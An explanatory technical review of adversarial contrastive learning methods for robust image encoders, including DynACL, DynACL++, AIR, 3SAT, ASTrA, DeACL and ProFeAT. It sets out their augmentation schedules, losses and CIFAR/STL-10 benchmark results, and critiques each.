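Supervised adversarial training usually shifts an image by a few pixels and sometimes flips it. Contrastive methods also crop tightly, change the colours and convert some images to greyscale. Luo and colleagues measured two side effects of these additional augmentations on CIFAR-10.

One problem with contrastive augmentation is that it makes the training images differ from the test images. In the DynACL paper, the statistical distance between augmented training images and unaltered test images was about six times as large with contrastive augmentation as with supervised augmentation. An encoder may therefore learn to resist attacks on heavily distorted images without becoming equally robust on ordinary ones.

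Contrastive augmentation also brings images from different classes closer together. If two images differ by less than 16/255 at every pixel value, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can turn both into the same picture, and no classifier can get both right. CIFAR-10 images from different classes stay further apart than this under supervised augmentation. Under contrastive augmentation, the smallest distance between them drops almost to zero, because some photographs contain solid black or white areas, and a tight crop of one can look exactly like a tight crop of another.

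The mismatch seems more important. The class distance is a minimum over 2.5 million altered images (50 versions of each training image), so a few blank crops can bring it to zero without affecting much of the training.

Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument about the mismatch. Let $\rho$ be the Wasserstein distance between the augmented images and the test images, roughly the average cost of turning one set into the other. With high probability, the expected test loss satisfies

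$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\text{aug}}[\phi_\gamma]+\varepsilon_n$$

Here $\phi_\gamma$ is a worst-case training loss in which $\gamma$ sets the attacker's penalty for moving an image, and $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks as the number of training images $n$ grows. They conclude from this inequality that a larger mismatch causes larger test errors. But it only gives an upper bound on the loss, and a higher bound doesn't imply a higher loss, so the experiments are better evidence for this claim.

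The simplest remedy would be a weaker, fixed augmentation strength. Luo and colleagues trained ACL at several strengths, using a single scale for all the augmentations that runs from 0 (flips alone) to 1 (ACL's defaults). Weaker augmentation improved robustness up to a point but lowered clean accuracy. The best compromise, a strength of about 0.5, reached 41.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, four points better than full strength but below the 46.23% of a supervised adversarially trained network.

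### The schedule

DynACL lowers the strength $s$ as training goes on. If $t$ is the current epoch, $T$ the total number of epochs and $K$ the decay period, then

$$s(t)=1-\left\lfloor\frac{t}{K}\right\rfloor\cdot\frac{K}{T}$$

The brackets round down, so the strength drops by $K/T$ every $K$ epochs and stays constant in between. Luo and colleagues used $T=1000$ and $K=50$, which gives 20 levels spaced 0.05 apart.

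The strength controls three operations:

- Cropping keeps a random share of the image's area, between $1-0.9s$ and 1, and stretches it back to 32 pixels square.
- Colour distortion happens with probability $0.8s$. It changes brightness, contrast and saturation by up to $0.4s$, and shifts the hue by up to $0.1s$ of the colour wheel.
- Conversion to greyscale happens with probability $0.2s$.

Horizontal flips keep a probability of one half throughout. Colour distortion fades fastest, because both its frequency and its size shrink with $s$.

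The loss weights follow the same schedule. DynACL takes the clean and attacked losses from ACL's dual-stream variant and combines them as

$$\mathcal{L}(t)=(1-w(t))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+(1+w(t))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},\qquad w(t)=\lambda\,(1-s(t))$$

The reweighting rate $\lambda$ is 2/3. At the start $w$ is zero, so the two losses count equally, as in ACL. At epoch 500 the augmentation strength is 0.5 and $w$ is 1/3, so the weights are 2/3 for the clean loss and 4/3 for the attacked loss.

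| Epochs | Strength | Smallest crop, share of area | Colour distortion: chance, largest change | Chance of greyscale | Clean weight | Attacked weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 1 | 10% | 80%, 40% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 250–299 | 0.75 | 32.5% | 60%, 30% | 15% | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 500–549 | 0.5 | 55% | 40%, 20% | 10% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 750–799 | 0.25 | 77.5% | 20%, 10% | 5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 950–999 | 0.05 | 95.5% | 4%, 2% | 1% | 0.37 | 1.63 |

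Luo and colleagues describe the schedule as ending at zero, but their formula gives a strength of 0.05 in the last 50 epochs. The difference hardly matters, because accuracy changed little even when they stopped weakening the augmentation at 0.3, which the schedule reaches at epoch 700. In that run, AutoAttack accuracy after the post-processing step described below was 45.89% instead of 46.46%, and clean accuracy was slightly higher.

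By the last epochs, two clean views of an image are nearly identical apart from flips, so matching them teaches the encoder very little. The attacked views still differ because PGD pushes them apart, which is probably why it helps to shift weight to the attacked loss as augmentation weakens. DynACL then mostly teaches the encoder to keep its output for a nearly unaltered image stable under attack, while the negatives prevent collapse.

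### DynACL++

Instance discrimination trains an encoder to tell two aeroplanes apart, but a classifier has to put them in the same class. To reduce this conflict, DynACL++ adds a short stage after pretraining that also uses no human labels.

1. Pass the training images through the clean branch (the encoder with its normalisation layers for clean inputs) and group the features with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearest of $k$ centres and then moves the centres, until the groups settle. Each image's group becomes its pseudo-label.
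2. Freeze the adversarial branch (the same encoder with the layers for attacked inputs), put a linear classification head on it, and train the head for 10 epochs on clean images and their pseudo-labels.
3. Unfreeze the branch and train it together with the head for 25 epochs, using the TRADES loss and the same pseudo-labels.

The clusters come from the clean branch because, as in ACL, that branch separates the classes of clean images better. The second step comes from research on ordinary finetuning, which found that training a whole network at once can distort its pretrained features. A new head starts with random weights, so its first gradients would push the encoder in arbitrary directions.

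### What the schedule and post-processing each add

Luo and colleagues tested the schedule and the post-processing separately on CIFAR-10.

| Pretraining | AutoAttack | PGD | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 37.62% | 40.44% | 79.32% |
| ACL with post-processing | 43.24% | 45.48% | 77.40% |
| DynACL (schedule only) | 45.04% | 48.40% | 77.41% |
| DynACL++ (both) | 46.46% | 49.21% | 79.81% |

The schedule alone adds 7.42 points under AutoAttack, and post-processing alone adds 5.62. Together they add only 8.84, so they must partly fix the same weakness. Perhaps post-processing also works by giving the encoder some adversarial training on images closer to the test images. The final accuracy of 46.46% is 0.23 points above that of the supervised network in the same comparison.

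Post-processing no longer helps if adversarial full finetuning (AFF) follows. After AFF, DynACL reached 50.54% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.31% for DynACL++ and 49.46% for ACL, so the schedule's lead over ACL also shrinks to about one point. Like post-processing, AFF trains the whole network with the TRADES loss, but it uses real labels, so there is little reason to train on guessed labels first. DynACL++ is therefore most useful when the encoder stays frozen. With a linear classifier trained on attacked images (ALF), it reached 47.95%, compared with 45.72% for DynACL and 40.91% for ACL.

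The decay period has little effect. With post-processing, AutoAttack accuracy was 45.77% when the strength changed every epoch, 45.99% when it changed every 25 epochs, 46.46% with 50 and 45.79% with 100. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model may not adapt to each level if the augmentation changes too often, but a spread of 0.69 points is weak support for this. Their run with constant augmentation scored 40.76%, which confirms that changing the strength helps. That run's clean accuracy was 70.83%, far below the 77.40% of post-processed ACL, so the two probably used different settings.

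The loss weights matter more. When the augmentation followed its schedule but both losses kept equal weight ($\lambda=0$), DynACL++ scored 44.81% under AutoAttack and 77.83% on clean images. Setting $\lambda$ to 2/3 raised these to 46.46% and 79.81%. Reweighting thus added 1.65 points under AutoAttack, slightly more than the 1.57 points the equal-weight version gained over post-processed ACL. So when both methods are post-processed, roughly half of DynACL's advantage over ACL comes from the loss weights, although DynACL is better known for its augmentation schedule.

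Giving the clean loss less weight improves accuracy on clean images. This is plausible because users deploy the adversarial branch, which the clean loss affects only through the shared convolutional weights. At $\lambda=1$, where the clean loss has almost no weight by the end of training, clean accuracy was highest, at 80.46%, and robustness fell by less than half a point.

DynACL also borrows two techniques from BYOL, a momentum encoder and a stop-gradient, which blocks the gradient on one side of each comparison. The schedule alone reached 44.92% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the full method's 45.04%, so neither technique explains DynACL's robustness. The schedule alone lowered clean accuracy by about 3.6 points compared with ACL, to 75.76%. Adding the stop-gradient lowered it further to 75.00%, and adding the momentum encoder as well raised it to 77.41%, recovering more than half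 of the drop.

### Longer pretraining

Supervised adversarial training can cause robust overfitting if it runs too long, meaning that robustness on test images falls while robustness on training images keeps rising. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, a supervised network began to overfit after about 100 epochs and eventually lost 12 points of robust accuracy. DynACL kept improving through 2,000 epochs.

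The schedule may not have caused this, since ACL's PGD accuracy also rose throughout its 1,000 epochs. In *ASTrA*, Chhipa, Vashishtha and colleagues (2025) trained ACL for 2,000 epochs and then ran AFF. AutoAttack accuracy was 49.61%, compared with 49.27% after the usual 1,000 epochs, but clean accuracy fell from 82.19% to 76.29%. They call this robust overfitting, although only clean accuracy fell.

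Even without overfitting in this sense, a model can be less robust on test images than on training images. *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation* reports that this gap remains large in label-free adversarial training. It suggests that the causes are too little variety in the data and too little regularisation of the model, and its remedy includes using more varied views and perturbing the model as well as the input. DynACL instead reduces variety by making its views more alike as training proceeds.

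There is some evidence that this makes the encoders generalize less well. In *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested CIFAR-10 encoders on images damaged by noise, blur, fog and the like. ACL scored 76.57% and DynACL 73.92% at the mildest level, but they were almost equal at the most severe. The authors suspect that weak augmentation late in training makes DynACL fit the CIFAR-10 images too closely. Results on other datasets are consistent with that. With frozen encoders on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 32.61% for ACL and 27.66% for DynACL, although DynACL was more robust under AutoAttack, with 11.01% against ACL's 9.98%. After AFF, DynACL was also slightly ahead of ACL on damaged images, so the problem mainly affects frozen encoders.

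### Adversarial invariant regularisation

Xu and colleagues' main contribution is an extra loss term, adversarial invariant regularisation (AIR), that works with either ACL or DynACL. They treat an image as a combination of content, which determines its class, and style, which random augmentation changes. The choice of augmentation should then not affect how the encoder compares an image with its altered and attacked versions.

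The term is easiest to understand without attacks, a version that Xu and colleagues took from earlier work on ordinary contrastive learning. Let $x$ be an unaltered image, $x^u$ the same image after augmentation $u$, $f$ the encoder and projector together, and $B$ the batch. Define

$$p_u(x)=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),f(x^u))/\tau)}{\sum_{x_k\in B}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x_k),f(x_k^u))/\tau)}$$

The denominator has the same form as in a contrastive loss, but it never compares different images. It adds up how similar each image is to its own altered version. So $p_u(x)$ is high when $x$ changes less under its augmentation than the rest of the batch does. For two augmentations $i$ and $j$, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

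$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{std}}=\sum_{x\in B}p_i(x)\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_j(x)}$$

For example, in a batch of two images with a temperature of 0.5, augmentation $i$ might leave both images with a similarity of 0.6 to their originals, so $p_i$ is 0.5 for each. If augmentation $j$ leaves the first image with a similarity of 0.2 and the second with 0.6, $p_j$ is 0.31 for the first and 0.69 for the second, and the penalty is about 0.08. If $j$ had lowered both similarities to 0.2, the penalty would be zero. The term therefore penalizes changes in relative similarity, and an augmentation that affects every image equally adds no penalty.

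AIR applies the same idea to attacked views. Write $\tilde{x}^u$ for the view $x^u$ after the attack. One quantity, $a_u(x)$, compares the original image with the attacked view, and another, $b_u(x)$, compares the attacked view with the clean view it came from:

$$a_u(x)=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),f(\tilde{x}^u))/\tau)}{\sum_{x_k\in B}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x_k),f(\tilde{x}_k^u))/\tau)},\qquad b_u(x)=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(\tilde{x}^u),f(x^u))/\tau)}{\sum_{x_k\in B}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(\tilde{x}_k^u),f(x_k^u))/\tau)}$$

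$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIR}}=\sum_{x\in B}a_i(x)\,b_i(x)\log\frac{a_i(x)\,b_i(x)}{a_j(x)\,b_j(x)}$$

The full objective is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACL}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{std}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIR}}$, or the same with DynACL's loss, and both weights are 0.5.

AIR allows an attack to move an image's features, as long as the damage, relative to the rest of the batch, is the same whichever augmentation came first. It also compares clean views with attacked ones, which ACL's own loss never does, and some of the benefit may come from that alone. Xu and colleagues describe the formula as a KL divergence, which is slightly loose because the products $a_u b_u$ don't add up to 1 over the batch. Multiplying $a$ and $b$ isn't essential, since ACL's AutoAttack accuracy was only 0.15 points lower when they penalised the two separately.

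The split into content and style is a simplification, because augmentation can also change the content. For example, a crop that keeps 10% of a photograph can remove the object.

These are the results with a frozen encoder, where each pair of figures gives the accuracy without and with the two extra terms:

| Dataset | Pretraining | AutoAttack | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ACL | 37.39% → 38.89% | 78.27% → 80.03% |
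| CIFAR-10 | DynACL | 45.05% → 45.17% | 75.39% → 78.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | ACL | 15.78% → 16.14% | 45.70% → 49.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | DynACL | 19.31% → 20.45% | 45.67% → 46.84% |
| STL-10 | ACL | 35.80% → 36.94% | 67.90% → 68.91% |
| STL-10 | DynACL | 46.49% → 47.66% | 69.59% → 72.30% |

All twelve figures improve, but the gains in robustness are small, and DynACL gains almost nothing on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues report standard deviations of less than 0.1 points for these AutoAttack scores, but they repeated only the finetuning, three times for each pretrained encoder. The deviations don't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the pretraining, so a gain of 0.12 points could be chance.

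AIR's gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also depends on the baseline. Xu and colleagues measured 75.39% with DynACL's published weights, while Luo and colleagues had reported 77.41%, only 0.67 points below the version with AIR. But the runs with AIR left out the momentum encoder and the stop-gradient. The fairest comparison is probably with Luo and colleagues' run without those techniques, which scored 44.92% under AutoAttack and 75.76% on clean images. Against that run, AIR improves robustness by 0.25 points and clean accuracy by 2.32.

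Most of the benefit comes from the adversarial term. On ACL, the clean term alone at a weight of 0.5 gave 37.51% under AutoAttack, barely above the baseline's 37.39%. The adversarial term alone gave 38.70%, and both together gave 38.89%.

AIR helps more when the encoder moves to a new dataset. In transfer from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, it raised ACL's AutoAttack accuracy from 25.41% to 28.00% and its clean accuracy from 56.53% to 61.91%. It also helped on the larger images of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet at 256 pixels square, where it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of DynACL with a ResNet-18 from 57.15% to 58.34%. The gain mostly disappears after AFF on CIFAR-10, where DynACL scored 50.52% without AIR and 50.60% with it.

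Combined with post-processing, AIR raised DynACL++ from 46.46% to 46.99% under AutoAttack and from 79.81% to 81.80% on clean images. In the same experiments, post-processing lowered accuracy on STL-10. AFF gave 45.64% after DynACL but only 41.84% after DynACL++, and a similar drop occurred with AIR. On CIFAR-10, post-processing before AFF made almost no difference. Errors in the pseudo-labels may do more lasting harm on STL-10 because it has only 5,000 labelled training images for correcting them.

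### Attacking unaltered images

DynACL attacks augmented images and weakens the augmentation over time. *3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2025) instead separates feature learning from training against attacks. Its encoder learns features from strongly augmented clean views throughout training, using BYOL's loss. It attacks only unaugmented images, and a second loss term pulls the output for each attacked image towards the output for its original. Each image needs one attack per step instead of two, which roughly halves the training time.

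The second term rewards collapse, like the agreement term that Gowal and colleagues rejected for BYORL. Fang and colleagues' own experiments did collapse when the term had its full weight from the start. They solved the problem with a schedule for the weight:

$$s(t)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{t-W}{T-W}\right)$$

Here $s$ multiplies the attacked loss, and $W$ is the number of warm-up epochs without adversarial training. For CIFAR-10 they set $W=0$, so the weight rises steadily from zero to nearly one. For CIFAR-100 they used 200 warm-up epochs out of 1,000, and the weight reaches one half at epoch 600. The warm-up raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 24.96% to 28.04%, and clean accuracy from 51.06% to 57.89%. Longer warm-ups raised or lowered robustness by about a point.

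On CIFAR-10, 3SAT scored 49.73% under AutoAttack and 89.14% on clean images, compared with 45.17% and 78.08% for DynACL with AIR. The larger gain is in clean accuracy, which fits the claim that strong augmentation is harmful mainly when the attack acts on the augmented images. However, 3SAT also replaces ACL's contrastive loss with BYOL's, which could explain some of the gain.

Fang and colleagues also dropped dual batch normalisation. When they put it back, the adversarial branch scored 38.42% under AutoAttack and 72.37% on clean images, both much worse than with a single shared set of normalisation layers. Jiang and colleagues had found that separate layers improved ACL, so whether they help evidently depends on the rest of the training method.

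The result after AFF is hard to believe. Fang and colleagues report 66.79% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.55% on clean images, while DynACL reached 50.54% and 81.84%. The best supervised ResNet-18 in their comparison had 55.54%. AFF normally trades clean accuracy for robustness, but here both are far above the usual range. A difference in the finetuning or evaluation seems a more likely cause than the pretraining schedule, so the SLF result is the better measure of what 3SAT adds.

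### Learning the attack schedule

ACL and DynACL keep their attack settings fixed throughout training. Chhipa and colleagues tried varying them. Changing the perturbation budget on a hand-made schedule during ACL training raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 37.65% to 38.40%, and choosing a random budget for each image gave 38.21%.

ASTrA trains a second network to choose the attack for each image. The network picks a budget between 3/255 and 15/255, a number of PGD steps between 3 and 14, and a step size. It learns by REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes a choice more likely when it leads to a high reward, because the settings are discrete and ordinary gradient descent can't be used. The reward is the encoder's contrastive loss on attacked views minus its loss on clean views. ASTrA also adds a third loss to ACL's two, which matches each clean view with its attacked copy.

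The complete method scored 46.40%, eight points above the hand-made schedule, but that comparison overstates the value of learned attacks because ASTrA also includes the third loss. Chhipa and colleagues tested the parts separately after AFF. ACL scored 49.27%, and adding the third loss alone raised this to 50.04%, learned attacks alone to 50.58%, and both to 50.84%. Adding learned attacks to DynACL raised its AutoAttack accuracy after AFF from 50.54% to 51.92%, so learned attacks seem to provide a benefit that the augmentation schedule doesn't.

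It is less clear what the second network learns. Chhipa and colleagues say that the clean part of the reward keeps attacks from becoming too destructive. But the published formula holds the encoder's weights fixed, so the clean loss doesn't depend on the attack. The reward should therefore favour the strongest attack available, yet late in training the network mostly chose budgets of 7/255, 11/255 and 13/255. Two of these exceed the usual test budget of 8/255, so part of the gain could come from training on larger perturbations.

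*Cluster-Guided Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Contrastive Learning* changes the attack's direction instead of its size. An attack on the contrastive loss is often ineffective when the batch contains no suitable images, so the paper uses clusters in the learned feature space to guide the attack. DynACL++ also uses such clusters, but only after pretraining.

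## Two-stage distillation in DeACL and ProFeAT

DynACL and 3SAT ease the conflict between strong augmentation and adversarial training within a single training run. Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning (DeACL; Zhang et al., 2022) instead splits training into two stages. The first stage trains an ordinary encoder without attacks. The second trains another encoder to resist attacks, using the ordinary encoder's outputs in place of labels. This is known as distillation, with the ordinary encoder as the teacher and the robust one as the student. *ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024) keeps the two stages but changes what the student has to copy.

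All accuracies below come from a frozen encoder with a linear classifier trained on clean images (SLF), unless stated otherwise.

### Settings that conflict

Zhang and colleagues list four settings on which contrastive learning and supervised adversarial training disagree.

| Setting | Contrastive learning | Supervised adversarial training | RoCL and ACL | AdvCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
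| Augmentation | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong on clean images, weak on attacked ones |
| Projector | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guard against collapse | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which limits overfitting. Contrastive learning needs little of it because strong augmentation already makes overfitting difficult. Adversarial training overfits easily, so it needs much more. It also doesn't need a projector or negatives, because the classifier uses the encoder's features directly and the labels already force different classes apart.

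RoCL and ACL took all four settings from contrastive learning. AdvCL uses a compromise for two of them, and its accuracy drops sharply if the attacked images are strongly augmented too. In a single run, a setting that suits one half of the task may hurt the other, but with two stages each half can have its own settings.

### DeACL's two stages

Stage one runs plain SimCLR for 1,000 epochs with strong augmentation, a projector and little weight decay. Stage two discards the projector and works as follows.

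1. Freeze the pretrained encoder as the teacher $f_1$, and copy its weights into the student $f_2$.
2. Take a batch of weakly augmented images and pass them through the teacher. The feature vector $f_1(x)$ is the pseudo-target for image $x$.
3. Run five PGD steps of 2/255 on each image, to make the student's output as dissimilar to the pseudo-target as possible.
4. Compute the loss below and update the student.

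The attack searches for

$$\delta^{\star}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(f_2(x+\delta),\,f_1(x)\big)$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DeACL}}=-\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_2(x),\,f_1(x)\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_2(x+\delta^{\star}),\,f_2(x)\big)$$

with $\lambda=2$. The matching term makes the student's clean features agree with the teacher's. The stability term makes its features for an attacked image agree with its own features for the clean one.

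DeACL's stage-two loss is TRADES with the teacher's feature vector in place of the label. As in TRADES, a constant output would minimize the stability term, but the teacher gives different images different vectors, so a student that matches them can't collapse. DeACL therefore needs no negatives in stage two. It differs slightly from TRADES in that its attack moves the student's output away from the teacher's clean output, while the stability term compares it with the student's own clean output. The two clean outputs get closer as the student learns to match the teacher.

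Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler loss that matches the student's features for attacked images directly to the teacher's, but it gave worse results. This is probably because the teacher isn't robust, so its features contain details that a small perturbation can change. With the stability term, the student can drop some of these details from both its clean and attacked features, whereas direct matching trains it to reproduce them all from an attacked image.

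Copying the teacher's weights into the student improves its robustness only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student reached 45.31% accuracy under AutoAttack when it started from the copied weights and 44.63% when it started from random ones. The student thus learns almost everything useful from the pseudo-targets.

That result also bears on whether robustness has to develop during label-free feature learning, a question BYORL's comparison with pseudo-labelling left open. DeACL shows that it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues point out that research on partly labelled training had reached a similar conclusion, since labelling the extra images before adversarial training worked better than doing both at once.

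### Changing one setting at a time

To test whether stage two really needs the settings of supervised adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues changed them one by one on CIFAR-10.

| Stage-two setting | AutoAttack | PGD | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeACL as published | 45.31% | 53.95% | 80.17% |
| Weight decay of 0.000001 | 34.77% | 40.45% | 81.88% |
| Strong augmentation, clean images only | 34.47% | 45.45% | 74.85% |
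| Strong augmentation, attacked images only | 7.62% | 18.36% | 79.93% |
| Strong augmentation, both | 6.93% | 17.43% | 48.12% |
| With a projector | 42.48% | 50.60% | 78.80% |
| With a contrastive term | 34.18% | 39.32% | 72.19% |

Every change towards contrastive learning lowers robustness, probably because the contrastive term pushes every pair of different images apart, including pairs that the teacher places close together, and so works against the matching term. Weight decay has a fairly clear optimum at 0.0005, which is also best for supervised adversarial training on this dataset. At 0.005, the AutoAttack score falls to 24.80%.

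The augmentation results are harder to generalize to other methods. ACL attacks strongly augmented images throughout training and still reaches 39.13% under AutoAttack in the same paper, so strong augmentation of attacked images can't generally be as harmful as it was in the experiment that reached only 7.62%. In that experiment, the stability term had to match a strongly augmented, attacked image with a weakly augmented clean one, which is harder than resisting the attack alone.

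With the weight decay that ACL uses, DeACL scores 34.77%, more than four points below ACL. Splitting the training into two stages therefore isn't enough to beat ACL, and much of DeACL's lead must come from better settings. A fair test would also have given ACL a larger weight decay and weaker augmentation. Zhang and colleagues admit that tuning the single-stage methods might improve them, but argue that the search would take a lot of compute and still end in a compromise. 3SAT later reached 49.73% in a single stage by attacking only unaugmented images, so separation evidently isn't the only way to resolve the conflict. DeACL's more certain advantage is much shorter training, because it runs no attacks during the long contrastive stage.

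### Choosing a teacher

Stage two works with any encoder as the teacher, which let Zhang and colleagues compare ordinary pretraining methods while keeping the adversarial stage the same.

| Teacher's pretraining | AutoAttack | PGD | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 45.31% | 53.95% | 80.17% |
| MoCo v2 | 46.29% | 53.97% | 80.56% |
| BYOL | 44.14% | 52.42% | 80.89% |
| Barlow Twins | 41.31% | 50.47% | 80.88% |
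| VICReg | 43.65% | 50.56% | 82.10% |

Barlow Twins and VICReg prevent collapse without negatives, by discouraging the entries of the output vector from carrying the same information.

AMOC, which uses a momentum encoder, led ACL by 4.6 points under PGD when both trained for 1,000 epochs. The methods they build on, MoCo v2 and SimCLR, differ by only 0.02 points under PGD and about one point under AutoAttack when used as teachers in DeACL. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AMOC's advantage probably comes from its training settings and not from momentum contrast. AMOC's own experiments with its memory banks also support this. But the evidence from teachers is indirect, because AMOC puts attacked images through its momentum encoder and memory banks, while MoCo v2 never processes an attacked image in DeACL. The comparison shows that the two methods make equally good ordinary features, but not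 whether momentum contrast helps during adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that contrastive teachers, meaning those trained with negatives, tend to give more robust students, but the differences between teachers are too small to support this. When Addepalli and colleagues reran DeACL with their own tuned SimCLR teacher, the AutoAttack score rose from 45.31% to 48.15%. That 2.84-point gain is larger than the gap between SimCLR and any other teacher in the table except Barlow Twins.

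The ProFeAT paper compares teachers on CIFAR-100, using a Wide-ResNet-34-10 and a variant of ProFeAT. It measures robust accuracy under GAMA, an attack that gives results close to AutoAttack's in much less time. With default settings for each method, students of SimCLR reached 26.13%, MoCo v3 26.65%, SimSiam 26.69% and BYOL 26.82%. Contrastive teachers no longer have an advantage here, since SimSiam and BYOL use no negatives. Barlow Twins again came last, with 24.48%.

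The length of the teacher's training makes a bigger difference. ProFeAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 20.86% with a teacher trained for 100 epochs, 24.15% with 200, 26.75% with 500 and 27.41% with 1,000. The teacher is never robust itself, but better ordinary features still make the student more robust.

### What a student loses by copying

DeACL gains little from a larger network. On CIFAR-100, Addepalli and colleagues measured its clean accuracy at 51.53% with a ResNet-18 and 52.92% with a Wide-ResNet-34-10, which has four times as many parameters. TRADES reached 59.87% with the larger network.

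ProFeAT attributes the student's weaker performance to a mismatch between what the teacher learned and what the student needs. SimCLR trains the teacher to recognise individual images, so its last layers mostly encode what helps with that task and only weakly encode classes. A student that copies these features gives most weight to the dominant ones and may lose the class information, which makes classes harder to separate with a linear classifier. A larger student can copy the features more closely, so if this explanation is right, the mismatch should hurt it more.

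They tested the idea first without any attacks, using the larger network for both teacher and student.

| Teacher's training | Projector on the student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | No | 70.85% | 64.90% |
| Labels | No | 80.86% | 80.40% |
| Labels, deliberately weaker | No | 69.96% | 71.73% |
| SimCLR | Yes | 70.85% | 73.14% |

A student distilled from a SimCLR teacher loses six points of accuracy relative to its teacher, while one distilled from a supervised teacher loses almost none. The result with the weaker supervised teacher rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that accuracy transfers only from highly accurate teachers.

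With a projector on the student, the loss compares the projector's output with the teacher's features, so the student's own features are freer to differ. Their average cosine similarity to the teacher's was 0.19, compared with 0.94 without a projector, and they classified images better than the teacher. The projector's output had a similarity of 0.92, and a classifier on that output scored 64.67%, about the same as the student without a projector. So the projector keeps the harmful part of the copying out of the student's own features.

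With DeACL's adversarial training added, the projector raised clean accuracy from 50.71% to 57.51% but slightly lowered robust accuracy under GAMA, from 24.63% to 24.10%. A TRADES-trained teacher, which matches the student's goal better, raised both above their original levels, to 54.86% and 27.17%. The mismatch between the teacher's and student's goals seems to explain DeACL's poor clean accuracy better than it explains any lack of robustness.

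### ProFeAT's loss and attack

Addepalli and colleagues found that applying the matching term only to the projected outputs and the stability term only to the features fails, even though in principle copying does less harm after the projector and the final classifier takes the features as input. The student scored 59.72% on clean images and 1.38% under attack. Giving the stability term far more weight made the features collapse, and clean accuracy dropped to 8.23%.

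They describe this as a difficult optimisation problem. One possible cause is that the student can easily satisfy the stability term by adding the same large vector to every image's features. This keeps the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features near 1 regardless of the attack, and a classifier can still use the small remaining differences between images.

ProFeAT therefore applies both terms in both places. If $g$ is the projector, the two losses are

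$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{feat}}=-\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_2(x),f_1(x)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_2(x+\delta),f_2(x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{proj}}=-\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(f_2(x)),g(f_1(x))\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(f_2(x+\delta)),g(f_2(x))\big)$$

and training minimises their average, with $\beta=8$. The feature loss has the same form as DeACL's.

ProFeAT takes the projector $g$ that SimCLR trained together with the teacher, freezes it, and uses it for both networks. SimCLR has already trained $g$ so that similarity between its outputs reflects the most important dimensions, which makes its output space a natural place to compare the student and teacher. Freezing $g$ also stops it from drifting towards an identity mapping, which would make the student's features copy the teacher's again.

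Other ways of adding the projector gave quite different results on CIFAR-100.

| Projector | Clean | GAMA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.35% | 27.86% |
| New, trainable, on the student only | 63.07% | 26.57% |
| Teacher's, frozen, on the student only | 40.43% | 22.23% |
| Teacher's, trainable, shared by both | 54.60% | 27.41% |
| Teacher's, frozen, on both (ProFeAT) | 61.05% | 27.41% |

A new projector raises clean accuracy two points more than reusing the teacher's does, so reuse doesn't explain the gain. Reusing the teacher's projector does give 0.84 points more robustness. When both networks share a trainable projector, its outputs collapse and the benefit disappears. The projector also has to be nonlinear, because clean accuracy was only 53.35% with a single linear layer.

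ProFeAT's attack also works in both places. It lowers the similarity between the student's projected output and the teacher's, and at the same time the similarity between the student's attacked and clean features:

$$\delta^{\star}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(g(f_2(x+\delta)),g(f_1(x))\big)+\mathrm{sim}\big(f_2(x+\delta),f_2(x)\big)$$

The choice of attack version has little effect on robust accuracy, which stayed between 26.62% and 27.44% across eight versions. The published version was second best.

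### Strong augmentation returns

ProFeAT gives the student strongly augmented images and the teacher weakly augmented ones. Addepalli and colleagues argue that strong augmentation produces more varied attacks, while weakly augmented images are easier for the teacher, which helps it produce better targets for the student.

Most of the gain comes from strong augmentation. With weak augmentation for both networks, the student scored 56.57% on clean images and 25.29% under the GAMA attack. Strong augmentation for both gave 60.76% and 27.21%, and ProFeAT's mixture gave 61.05% and 27.41%.

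This seems to contradict DeACL's experiments, where strong augmentation nearly destroyed the student's robustness, but the two papers use "strong" for different augmentations. DeACL tested SimCLR's, which combine random crops stretched to full size, colour changes, blur and solarisation (inverting bright pixels). ProFeAT uses AutoAugment, a learned selection of distortions such as rotation, shearing and colour changes, and then shifts the image slightly. AutoAugment usually leaves most of the object in the picture, which a tight crop may not. The results are compatible if tight cropping is the main problem, but neither paper tested cropping separately.

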